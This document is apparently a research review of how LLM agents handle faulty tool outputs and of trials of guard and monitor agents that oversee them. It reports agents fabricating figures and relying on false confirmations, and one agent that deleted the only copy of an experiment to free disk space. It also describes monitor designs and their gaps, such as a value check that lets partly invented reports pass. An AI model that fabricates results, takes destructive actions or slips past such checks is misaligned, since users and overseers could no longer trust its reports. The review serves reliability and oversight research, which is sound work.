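| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. When Haiku did not find the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time. Counting only correct answers would make the two models look nearly equal, although a user could trust DeepSeek's answers much more.

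The results also depended on the fault:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Command error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
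| File not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Every agent fabricated more with partial data than with any other fault. The 38.3% figure is probably an underestimate of this effect, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the output had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that whether a run ends in fabrication depends more on the kind of fault than on the model. In their analysis, the kind of fault explains 6.1% of the variation and the model explains 3.8%. Most of the variation must therefore have other sources, such as the task or chance. The comparison also depends on which models and faults the researchers chose.

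The success rate after a denied permission was very low partly because the testbed barred agents from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this rule, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%, so repairing the fault required a fairly capable agent. The rule may be sensible in a real workplace, where an agent that gives itself access to a file might be breaking company policy.

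### The evidence for silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues attribute the effect of partial data to silent ingestion, in which the agent doesn't notice that the data is faulty. An alternative explanation is that agents fabricate after repeated failures have used up their steps and filled the context with errors.

One experiment changed only the content of the faulty output. The same tool failed at the same point in the same tasks, but it returned either misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. The agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with the message. They were also correct more often with the message (60.5%) than with partial data (42.0%). The message seems to have prompted them to look for the data elsewhere.

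The size of the effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated values in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after the message. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% and 33% of runs, respectively, so it often made up a value even without partial data. Silent ingestion describes DeepSeek's fabrications well but explains only a small part of Llama's.

Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed. Across the persistent faults, agents that repeated it at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it three or more times. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that agents fabricate after many retries. A partial result does not count as a visible failure, so runs with partial data tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. In runs where permission was denied or a login was required,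 every failure was visible, and fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This fits silent ingestion, since an agent that suspected a problem would probably have tried again or looked elsewhere. A retry would have returned degraded data again, but the agent could not have known that.

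Removing the agents' written reasoning increased fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This is to be expected if agents fail because they don't notice the fault, since writing out their reasoning should make them examine the data. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Written reasoning seems to have helped the agents recognise that they did not have an answer, but not to find one.

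Kaynar and colleagues also added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. This lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, and from 15% to 6% after a denied permission. It made no real difference with partial data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%. An agent that adds up half a table has no sign that it is inventing a value, so it has no reason to apply the instruction.

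Kraishan directly measured whether agents notice faulty tool outputs, using 1,920 runs with six models. Each faulty run contained a single fault, after which the tools worked normally. Another model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the output as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of runs with no fault. Part of the 58.8% may therefore come from complaints unrelated to the planted fault.

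The rate was almost identical for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters (91 to 92%), although these faults call for different responses. The agent only has to read an error message to notice them. To notice a wrong value, it must compare the value with something else. For example, a reported amount of fuel may be more than the tank can hold. Prompting two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was as expected did not help. They noticed wrong values in 59.6% of runs with the prompt and 60.6% without it.

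In Kraishan's tests, models trained to reason at length mentioned faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. This seems to conflict with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps, but they compared the same agents with and without it, while Kraishan compared separately configured models. Kraishan's measure also counts only what the agent writes in its message, so it would miss a model that noticed a problem without mentioning it.

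### Wrong data compared with open failure

These studies seem to disagree about which faults do the most harm. Partial data caused the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' testbed, but execution failures reduced success the most in *AgentNoiseBench*. In Kraishan's experiment, only a missing tool clearly made agents less likely to reach the same final state as in a fault-free run. They reached it in 39.9% of runs with a missing tool and 60.4% of runs with a wrong value. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, so the wrong value had no clear effect.

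Separating two kinds of harm resolves most of the disagreement. An open failure can make a task impossible, especially if the agent has no other way to get the data. A plausible wrong output lets the agent finish, but with a wrong answer. A benchmark that measures only success counts both as the same failure, and one that checks only the final state of a database can miss the wrong answer, because the database is still correct when an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user.

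How bad each fault is therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose that an honest failure costs the user 1 unit, a fabrication costs *c* units and a correct answer costs nothing. With the rates from Kaynar and colleagues, the average costs of 100 runs are

partial data: 38.3*c* + 22.2

permission denied: 15.3*c* + 78.1

Partial data is worse when *c* is above about 2.4. It is worse than a timeout, which has a harm score of 14.7*c* + 25.3, whenever *c* is above about 0.13. For most work in which somebody acts on the answer, a confident wrong figure probably does several times as much harm as a message that the data is missing. In that case, plausible wrong data does more harm than open failure, even though open failure sometimes stops more tasks.

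The search experiments suggest the same thing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 when given distractors and 22.3 when given no evidence. A guard that replaced wrong outputs with explicit errors could therefore help even if it had no correct data to offer. How much it helped would depend on what the agent could do without the output. Qwen2.5-7B had a fair amount of knowledge to fall back on, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 on the same questions without evidence.

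### Do stronger models do better?

Faulty tool outputs tend to affect stronger models less in these experiments, but they still cause failures. In *AgentNoiseBench*, o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with thinking lost 19 to 25% of their success on τ²-bench, while several weaker models lost more than 40%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in only 5.5% of its faulty runs, but in 27.2% when the data was partial.

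*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. The agents handled customer requests for a shop and an airline, and each agent received faults only in tasks it had already completed without them. *SSCBench* then recorded whether the agent used the false information as fact.

One fault changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound date, which appeared correctly in the same output. The agents used the false return date in all 149 runs. Another fault changed the payment type on a reservation, and the agents used the false type in 89 of 150 runs, even though the same output contained contradicting information. These models are far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure to question a well-formed output is not limited to weak or old models. However, the agents had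 no particular reason to check the date, and they might do better on a task that depended on the order of the flights.

A third fault was a false confirmation. The agent tried to change a reservation, and the tool reported success but left the reservation unchanged. The agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. He and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents ignored the evidence, because an agent has to reread the reservation to see that nothing has changed. The agent did so before first relying on the confirmation in only 17 of the 101 runs. In another 27, it reread the reservation afterwards, and in 26 of those it had dropped the false claim by the end. In the remaining 57, it never reread the reservation.

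On this fault, the models differed sharply in whether and when they reread the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it before making any claim in all 29 runs and relied on the false confirmation only once. GPT-5.6 Terra relied on the false confirmation in all 25 runs and usually reread the reservation only afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread it and was wrong in all 30 runs. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number that did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

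None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates are poor estimates for those models. Better models will probably catch more faults that contradict something in their context, and they may recheck their work more often. But the results for false confirmations suggest that developers need not wait for better models, because rereading the record after every change would expose a false confirmation whichever model the agent uses.

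## Studies of recorded runs: where errors start and how far they travel

Experiments with broken tools show how a bad output can affect an agent, but the researchers chose how often the tools would break. To find out what goes wrong in ordinary runs, several groups have gone through the records and marked the steps where errors occurred.

### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues published an analysis of 1,851 agent runs on Linux terminal tasks (which they call "computer use"), 565 on real software issues, and 102 on biological data analysis. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps and used models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

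A step counts as a mistake if the agent's reasoning or action changes the course of the task, is wrong given what the agent knew at that point, and leads away from a solution. Two people looked for the first mistake in each run. They agreed well on whether there was one (Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and on where it was (0.73).

| | Solved the task | Failed |
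|---|---|---|
| Runs with a first mistake | 343 | 779 |
| Runs without one | 808 | 588 |

Agents recovered from their first mistake, meaning they still solved the task, in 30.5% of the runs that had one. In 38.5%, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% the agent kept going without correcting it. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of no recovery, no detection and continued action the "failure signature" of long runs. But only 13.7% of runs had all three, so this is not the usual way for a run to fail. If the three were unrelated, they would occur together in about 19% of runs.

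The low recovery rate applies to serious mistakes, because the definition leaves out slips that do not lead away from a solution. Agents seem to fix most of their small errors, even in runs that fail. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marked every local error in 50 failed runs, 381 in total. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the errors that were not the decisive one in their run. Another 6.6% did no harm, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two but never used the count.

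Failed runs also tend to look normal at the end. Annotators considered the last step correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. A passing result can be misleading too. One agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space, and the benchmark scored its run as solved. Between 3 and 14 solved runs were judged to include an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model did the judging.

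### Why failed commands are mostly symptoms

A language model sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 78 types in ten families. It also judged whether each mistake was fresh or followed from an earlier one. These are five of the families:

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Fresh mistakes within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
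| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |

Action mistakes include commands that the system rejects and repeats of commands that have already failed. They make up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes, while planning and reasoning mistakes make up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes. Most action mistakes result from something earlier in the run. For example, if an agent wrongly believes that a program is installed, every command that uses it will fail. A guard that blocked these commands one at a time would not correct the false belief.

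Still, action errors are so common that the 35% not caused by earlier errors come to about 1,100, compared with about 770 for planning and 520 for reasoning. Checking commands before they run would catch many of these original errors as well as errors caused by earlier ones.

The share of mistakes that are new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last third. A guard that first checks a run near its end will therefore mostly find consequences, and it may have to go back many steps to find the original mistake. Wrong assumptions about tools and setup become less common as the run goes on, while mistakes in checking the work or declaring it finished appear mainly towards the end.

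A second language model agreed fairly well with the first on the family of each mistake (kappa of 0.66) and on whether the mistake was new (0.64). Agreement on the exact type was only 0.30, so the counts for individual types are unreliable.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each environment gives. In software work, a failing test shows that something is wrong and a passing test confirms the repair, so the agent can recover without understanding its original mistake. Terminal tasks often lack such a check.

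Within each domain, agents recovered about as often whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered 76% of the time in both cases, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they hadn't. If this holds up, a guard that only tells the agent it has made a mistake may achieve little. It would also need to give the agent a way to test the correction.

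The explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. The domains also differ in other ways. Terminal runs with mistakes averaged 7.5 wrong steps, compared with 2.8 for software, so recovering from them may have been harder. An experiment could test the explanation by giving the same agents the same software tasks with and without test results. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional, and their paper still has placeholders where some of the supporting analyses should be.

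### How early runs go wrong

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University published a study of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. All but seven runs came from *Who&When*, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the *Who&When* runs, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

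The 18% figure makes the delay seem longer than it usually was. Most of the runs came from a system with a median run length of about nine steps, so a fault at the second step is already about a fifth of the way in. The median distance from fault to failure was 5.5 steps.

People had already marked a decisive step in 88 of these runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agents later acted on.

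The position of errors varies more in other collections. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues released as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 on terminal tasks and step 14 on software tasks, although the median run lengths were almost the same (24 and 23 steps). Qi and colleagues had people label 486 failed customer-service and software runs, and the decisive error often came in the middle or later. In both kinds of task, the agent spends many steps questioning the customer or exploring the code before it makes its important decisions.

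The definitions also differ. Wang and colleagues look for the first departure that leads to the failure, while Qi and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A wrong assumption in the plan might be harmless until the agent acts on it, so a failure can originate early in a run while the decisive error comes late. Under either definition, a guard that checks only the opening plan will miss many errors.

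### Evidence that agents left unused

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), Wang and colleagues found evidence in the record that contradicted the agents' error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared. The agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in another 19, for a combined 88%. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

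In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but relied on the same belief, so they soon ran into the same problem again.

These figures come only from failed runs. If an agent notices contrary evidence, corrects its belief and succeeds, its run never enters the sample, so it is not surprising that the study found no fully successful correction. For the same reason, the 88% does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Measuring that would require applying the same procedure to successful runs. The reader also knew that each run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to spot than they would be during the run.

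Research agents, which search the web and write reports, also leave evidence unused. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) list "noise domination" among four possible root causes of a wrong answer. They define it as retrieving relevant evidence but underusing it. This is narrower than the name, which suggests that irrelevant text misled the agent. To measure it, they group the retrieved passages by topic, rank the groups by relevance, and penalise an agent for ignoring a highly ranked group while using lower-ranked ones.

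A language model reviewed six systems' runs on 50 short-answer questions and identified the earliest error that caused each failed run to fail. For most systems, the most common cause was fabrication, meaning a claim that the retrieved documents did not support. Noise domination was a separate cause, but usually not the main one. The other two possible causes were a plan that strayed from the question and a neglected condition.

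The agents underused evidence the most late in the run, even though the search results were improving. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents stop attending to new information once early findings have filled the context, which would fit the experiments on context rot. The agents also favoured facts repeated in several passages over equally relevant facts that appeared only once.

The frequencies would not hold in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two trial agents had done especially badly on them. The other 25 have no correct answer and make up half of the 50 questions in the root-cause analysis, which probably raises the share of fabrication.

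### Tool output or the agent's own decision?

In most of these failures, the agent's own choices seem to be the origin. Wang and colleagues classify the 95 origins as follows:

| Origin of the error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or tool argument | 26% |
| Tool output or message misread or dropped | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8% |
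| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4% |
| Fault in an external system | 1% |

Only about 8% of errors began in a tool or an external system. But an agent's own error can come back to it through a tool. In some runs, the agent passed a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" to a tool as if it were a real value, and the tool reported success.

Qi and colleagues classify decisive errors by what they contradict. On the customer-service tasks, 52.4% of these errors conflicted with the task instructions and 46.3% with something earlier in the run, such as a tool output. The other two categories, contradictions within a single step and abnormal responses from the environment, together made up 1.3% on these tasks and 2.5% on the software tasks. So when an error involved a tool output, the agent had usually received the right information and then contradicted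 it.

*Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) analysed 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. For each model, between 27% and 30% of failures began when the agent did not gather the information it needed. The paper's classification includes mistakes in processing tool outputs but has no category for outputs that were already false when the agent received them.

These low shares are weak evidence about tools in everyday use, because benchmark tools mostly work. A simulated airline database, for example, returns the true reservation every time. A company's tools may return stale or partial records far more often. The share of failures that begin in a tool would then be higher, even with the same agents.

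The labelling can also hide faults outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 *Who&When* runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter ended the run with an error. In 25 of those 26, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed an agent in all 25.

Undetected false outputs are even harder to count. Rahman and colleagues never label a tool output as an error, and they judge each step by what the agent knew at the time. By those rules, the agent that totalled half of a revenue table made no mistake. Its run would be among the 588 failures (43% of the study's total) with no identifiable first mistake. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as failures that built up gradually, but some may be runs in which the agent reasoned correctly from a bad output. Finding them would require checking the tool outputs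 against the original data.

### Does one error cause the next?

In the software runs, a step was 13.7 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong as when it was correct. In the terminal runs, it was 10.9 times as likely (58.1% compared with 5.3%). Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that errors spread, but errors would also cluster if some tasks were much harder than others.

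Suppose that 90% of runs are on easy tasks, where each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and 10% are on hard tasks, where the chance is 50%. Suppose also that all runs are equally long and that no error affects any other. Across all runs, a step is then wrong 42.5% of the time after a wrong step and 3.6% of the time after a right one. The difference is twelvefold even though no errors spread, and both rates are close to the actual rates for software (40.4% and 3.0%).

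In a rough check based on the published totals, the multiplier falls to about five in both domains when runs without mistakes are excluded. That figure has its own bias, because it leaves out some runs that avoided mistakes only by luck, and the remaining runs still differ in difficulty. A better test would compare repeated runs of the same agent on the same task.

Experiments give firmer evidence that errors spread. Sinha and colleagues had already shown this by planting wrong answers in a model's history. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument of an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it. For instance, an agent that asked for London's weather might receive Manchester's. Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result.

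Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's tool calls all ran without a formatting error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is less reliable because it selects runs by something that happened after the change. In more than half of the pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The tools were simulated and most of the models are old, so the effect's size may differ for current agents.

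Gurram also had three language models judge the same pairs, and by majority vote the rise was only 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a short task description that did not contain the correct values, so they often could not tell that a temperature belonged to the wrong city. The models that labelled the recorded runs had more information, since they read the whole run. But Wang and colleagues did not have a person check Claude's labels, and they expect that such a check would change some of the origins in their table.

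### Controls that might have reached the errors

For each of the 95 failures, Claude also recorded which controls could have seen the error and acted on the affected part of the system. It then chose the most direct one. These were the main candidates:

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
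| Goal and limits of the task fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Beliefs checked against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Source required for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 runs |

Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

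These are judgements about what a control could have done; Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the agents with one in place. The 74% for an independent judge is close to the 72% of runs that contained contrary evidence, as one would expect if the judge mainly needed contrary evidence to read. In practice, the judge would have to notice that evidence among everything else in the record, and the agent would have to change course. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway.

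The sample also can't show how much good work the controls would interrupt, because it includes no successful runs. A judge that objected to every run would catch all 95 of these errors, but it would also interrupt every run that was going well.

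## Trials of guard agents that check and correct a run

Wang and colleagues had only records to use in judging which controls might have prevented a failure. Testing whether a guard works requires running the same agents with and without it. One of the first such trials, in August 2025, came from the team behind AWorld, an open-source agent framework from the Chinese technology company Ant Group.

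### A guard that the agent calls

In *Profile-Aware Maneuvering* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an Execution Agent works on the task with tools such as web search and a code interpreter, and a Guard Agent reviews its reasoning. The guard is one of the Execution Agent's tools, so the Execution Agent decides when to call it, but its instructions require a call during a review phase before the final answer. Xie and colleagues write that the Execution Agent also calls the guard when it is stuck, but they don't report how many calls it made.

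The guard reads the original task, a question from the Execution Agent, and any reasoning and findings the agent sends. It has no tools. It can reply that it found no oversights, offer a hint, or redirect the agent if the reasoning is seriously wrong. The agent can ignore these replies, so they are corrective directives.

In one run, the agent was filling in a crossword and had HASAN at 6 Across. It inferred that 2 Down had to start with H, which ruled out its answer, LASIK. The guard explained that crossing words share the letter in the square where they meet, which need not be the first letter of either word. It also pointed out a real conflict elsewhere in the grid.

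Both agents run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the guard has no knowledge that the Execution Agent lacks. Xie and colleagues think the guard helps because it starts with a short, fresh context in which the important details stand out. The experiments on long contexts make this explanation plausible, but Xie and colleagues did not test it, for example by varying how much of the run the guard reads.

This guard would probably do little against bad tool outputs, because its instructions forbid it to judge whether search results are authentic. An agent that received only half a table and didn't notice would also have no reason to ask the guard about it, and would give the guard the wrong total as a fact. Xie and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving the guard its own tools for checking facts.

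### What the guard added on GAIA

Xie and colleagues tested four setups on 109 GAIA questions, excluding the hardest level, and ran each setup three times. The last column gives the share of questions that each setup solved in at least one run.

| Setup | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 32.1% | 30.3% | 32.1% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
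| Single agent with tools | 56.9% | 63.3% | 64.2% | 61.5% | 80.7% |
| Agent with guard | 70.6% | 64.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% | 82.6% |
| Agent with profiled guard | 72.5% | 70.6% | 69.7% | 71.0% | 84.4% |

Tools added 30 points, and the plain guard added another 5.5, or six more correct answers per run. Most of the guard's gain comes from two extreme runs, the single agent's worst (62 correct) and the guarded agent's best (77). In the other runs, the single agent got 69 and 70 questions right, and the guarded agent got 70 and 72.

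A bad run can have causes unrelated to reasoning. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports that another agent scored 44, 43, 43 and 43 out of 53 in four complete runs on GAIA's easiest level. In two further runs, infrastructure failures left three or four tasks unanswered. Even in the two closest complete runs, five tasks were right in one and wrong in the other.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that the guard makes the agent more stable, because the standard deviation between runs was 17% lower with it. Three runs are far too few to show this. If scores vary roughly normally, the standard deviations of two equally stable systems would differ by at least that much in about four out of five such comparisons.

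A later version of the paper added the profiled guard, whose prompt includes a description of the Execution Agent's typical failures. The researchers ran the agent on 62 other GAIA problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the description after reading the full logs and the correct answers. According to this profile, the agent invents data when it can't find any, trusts search snippets without opening the page, and accepts truncated lists as complete.

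With the profile, the guarded agent's worst run (76 correct) beat the single agent's best (70), so this gain is less likely to be due to chance. But it may not depend on having a guard. The profile contains new information drawn from 62 marked problems, and the researchers did not test putting that information in the Execution Agent's own prompt.

The paper's worked example of the profiled guard isn't encouraging either. The agent had to name the compound that mediates agglutination, the clumping of particles, in an immune pathway. It proposed "Fc receptor", the guard objected that the antibody itself does this, and the agent then answered "Immunoglobulin G". The scoring program marked this answer incorrect, although a summary of the log suggests the answer key may be wrong.

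### Would a second attempt have done as well?

A guard uses extra computation that the agent could have used to think longer or try again. Xie and colleagues do not report how much computation the guard used, and they did not compare it with a single agent given the same total amount.

Extra attempts could have helped a lot, since the single agent solved 88 of the questions (80.7%) at least once in three runs. But a user who doesn't know the answers needs a way to choose between attempts, such as taking the most common answer. The published totals don't show how well this would have worked. The single agent gave 201 correct answers to those 88 questions over the three runs, so anywhere from 57 to 88 questions could have had the correct answer in at least two runs. A majority vote could therefore have scored much lower or much higher than the guarded agent's average of 73.

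Studies of teams of agents give some reason to doubt the value of guards. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that take several steps of reasoning, when both had the same number of thinking tokens. In *PACE* (2026), debating agents beat single agents by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, a limit that cut off the reasoning in both setups, but trailed by 2.3 to 3.5 points at budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. This is only indirect evidence about guards, because debating a question is quite different from reviewing a long run full of tool outputs.

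*RSure-Agent* (2026), an agent that analyses satellite and aerial images, comes closer to a test with equal resources. Every version could make up to ten tool calls, including any used for checking. Checking each tool output before it entered the agent's history raised accuracy by 3.2 points over the unguarded agent. Reviewing the final answer raised it by 2.0 points, and judging tool outputs mainly from the context of the task raised it by 0.4. The most successful check also used evidence about how the tool had processed the image and how reliable it usually was for that kind of task. The limit covers only tool calls, so the versions may still have differed in how much computation the model used.

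### How the Monitor works

Kaynar and colleagues tested the Monitor on their broken files and databases. It steps in without being asked by the agent, and it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents it supervises.

Once an error appears in the record, the Monitor reviews the run after every step. It looks for five patterns: repeating a call that cannot succeed, drifting to a different question, inventing an answer, giving up too early, and misreading an error message. If it finds one, it can add a directive to the agent's next turn, up to five times per run. Its advice depends on the fault: the agent should retry once or twice after a timeout, but look for another source or report that the data is unavailable if permission is denied.

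When the agent submits an answer, the Monitor's code first recomputes any sum, average or count the task asks for and rejects the answer if the figures differ. It then searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and rejects the answer if it finds none of them. The recomputation has to come first because a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool output, so the search alone would reject it.

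If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result. An answer that passes these checks goes to the LLM, which judges only whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task. The LLM is instructed not to reject an honest report that data is missing.

The search for values passes an answer if even one of its main values appears in a tool output, so a report with one real figure and one invented figure could pass.

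### What the Monitor achieved

These are the results for runs with a planned fault, as percentages:

| Outcome | No Monitor | Full Monitor | Without the drift check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 33.0 | 31.9 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| Fabricated when data was partial | 38.3 | 32.1 | 40.7 |

The Monitor reduced fabrication for all four agents. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4.

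With the Monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers fell by 5.7 points to about 57%, and its fabrications fell by 6.9 points, so its honest failures must have risen by 12.6 points. The Monitor is still worth having for Haiku if a fabrication does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an honest failure.

A flaw in the recomputation may explain part of the loss. When a task asked for a derived value, such as a converted total, the code computed the wrong quantity and rejected some correct answers. An accurate agent has more correct answers to lose this way, but DeepSeek was even more accurate and still gained.

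The large gains for the two Llama models may be partly due to advice from a much stronger model. Kaynar and colleagues did not test Sonnet 4.6 as the agent or pair any agent with a Monitor of equal or lesser ability. The trial therefore shows that a strong model can help weaker ones recover from tool failures, but not that separate supervision helps an agent of equal ability.

Kaynar and colleagues call the version without the drift check "code-only". Its final checks use only code, but it seems to have kept the LLM supervisor that runs after errors. They report no results for the final checks alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from supervising the steps and how much from checking the answer.

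The Monitor was weakest on partial data. Its supervisor has suitable advice for this fault, to retry once and then treat the data as unavailable. But with no visible error to trigger it, the Monitor did not act in 224 of the 324 runs, and its final checks accept totals like the one in the revenue example. The fall from 38.3% to 32.1% could be due to chance, given the number of runs and the slight rise without the drift check.

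### Why asking a model to judge failed

In an early version of the Monitor, the LLM simply judged whether the final answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the LLM was judging whether answers were correct, which it had no way to verify.

Suppose an agent can't open a file, finds the same figures in a database and reports the right total. The record shows a serious error followed by a confidently stated number, just as it might if the agent had made the number up. A judge without the correct answer has to go by how suspicious the run looks. Code can reliably check whether the reported number appears in the tool outputs, though that is a narrower question.

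The remaining use of the LLM, the drift check, fits this explanation. A model needs only the task and the answer to judge whether the answer addresses the right question. With the drift check, correct answers rose by 1.6 points and fabrications fell by 2.6.

### Checks before and after a tool call

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) place their guard in front of every tool call. The benchmark has 580 scenarios that use simulated tools in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Almost a third of them contain a planted problem, such as partial data or a malicious instruction in a tool output.

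Before each tool step, the guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs three simultaneous checks for wrong or missing arguments, required tools the agent has skipped, and redundant or irrelevant calls. If the call passes all three, it goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the combined feedback, for example that a user ID is missing, and revises its plan. If the problem remains after two retries, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person.

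With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 30 of the 151 runs that had failed without the guard succeeded with it (a recovery rate of 19.9%), and 2 of the 429 that had succeeded without it failed (a disruption rate of 0.5%). Across six models, the guard raised the overall score by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but made almost no difference for Opus, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 Pro.

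The disruption rate, 2 of 429 successful runs, is surprisingly low. Even without a guard, agents often get different results when they repeat a task, as the five changed outcomes in 53 GAIA tasks show. Repeating the runs without the guard would probably have ruined more of the successes and rescued some of the 151 failures by luck. Naik and colleagues do not report this comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 30 rescues the guard caused. Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results, which may favour a guard that runs on the same model.

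The most common mistake for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.2 Pro was leaving out a required call, which accounted for 46 to 57% of their failures. The guard looks for skipped tools, but it runs only when the agent proposes a call, so nothing triggers it if the agent skips its last call and answers. This may be one reason 121 of the 151 failures remained.

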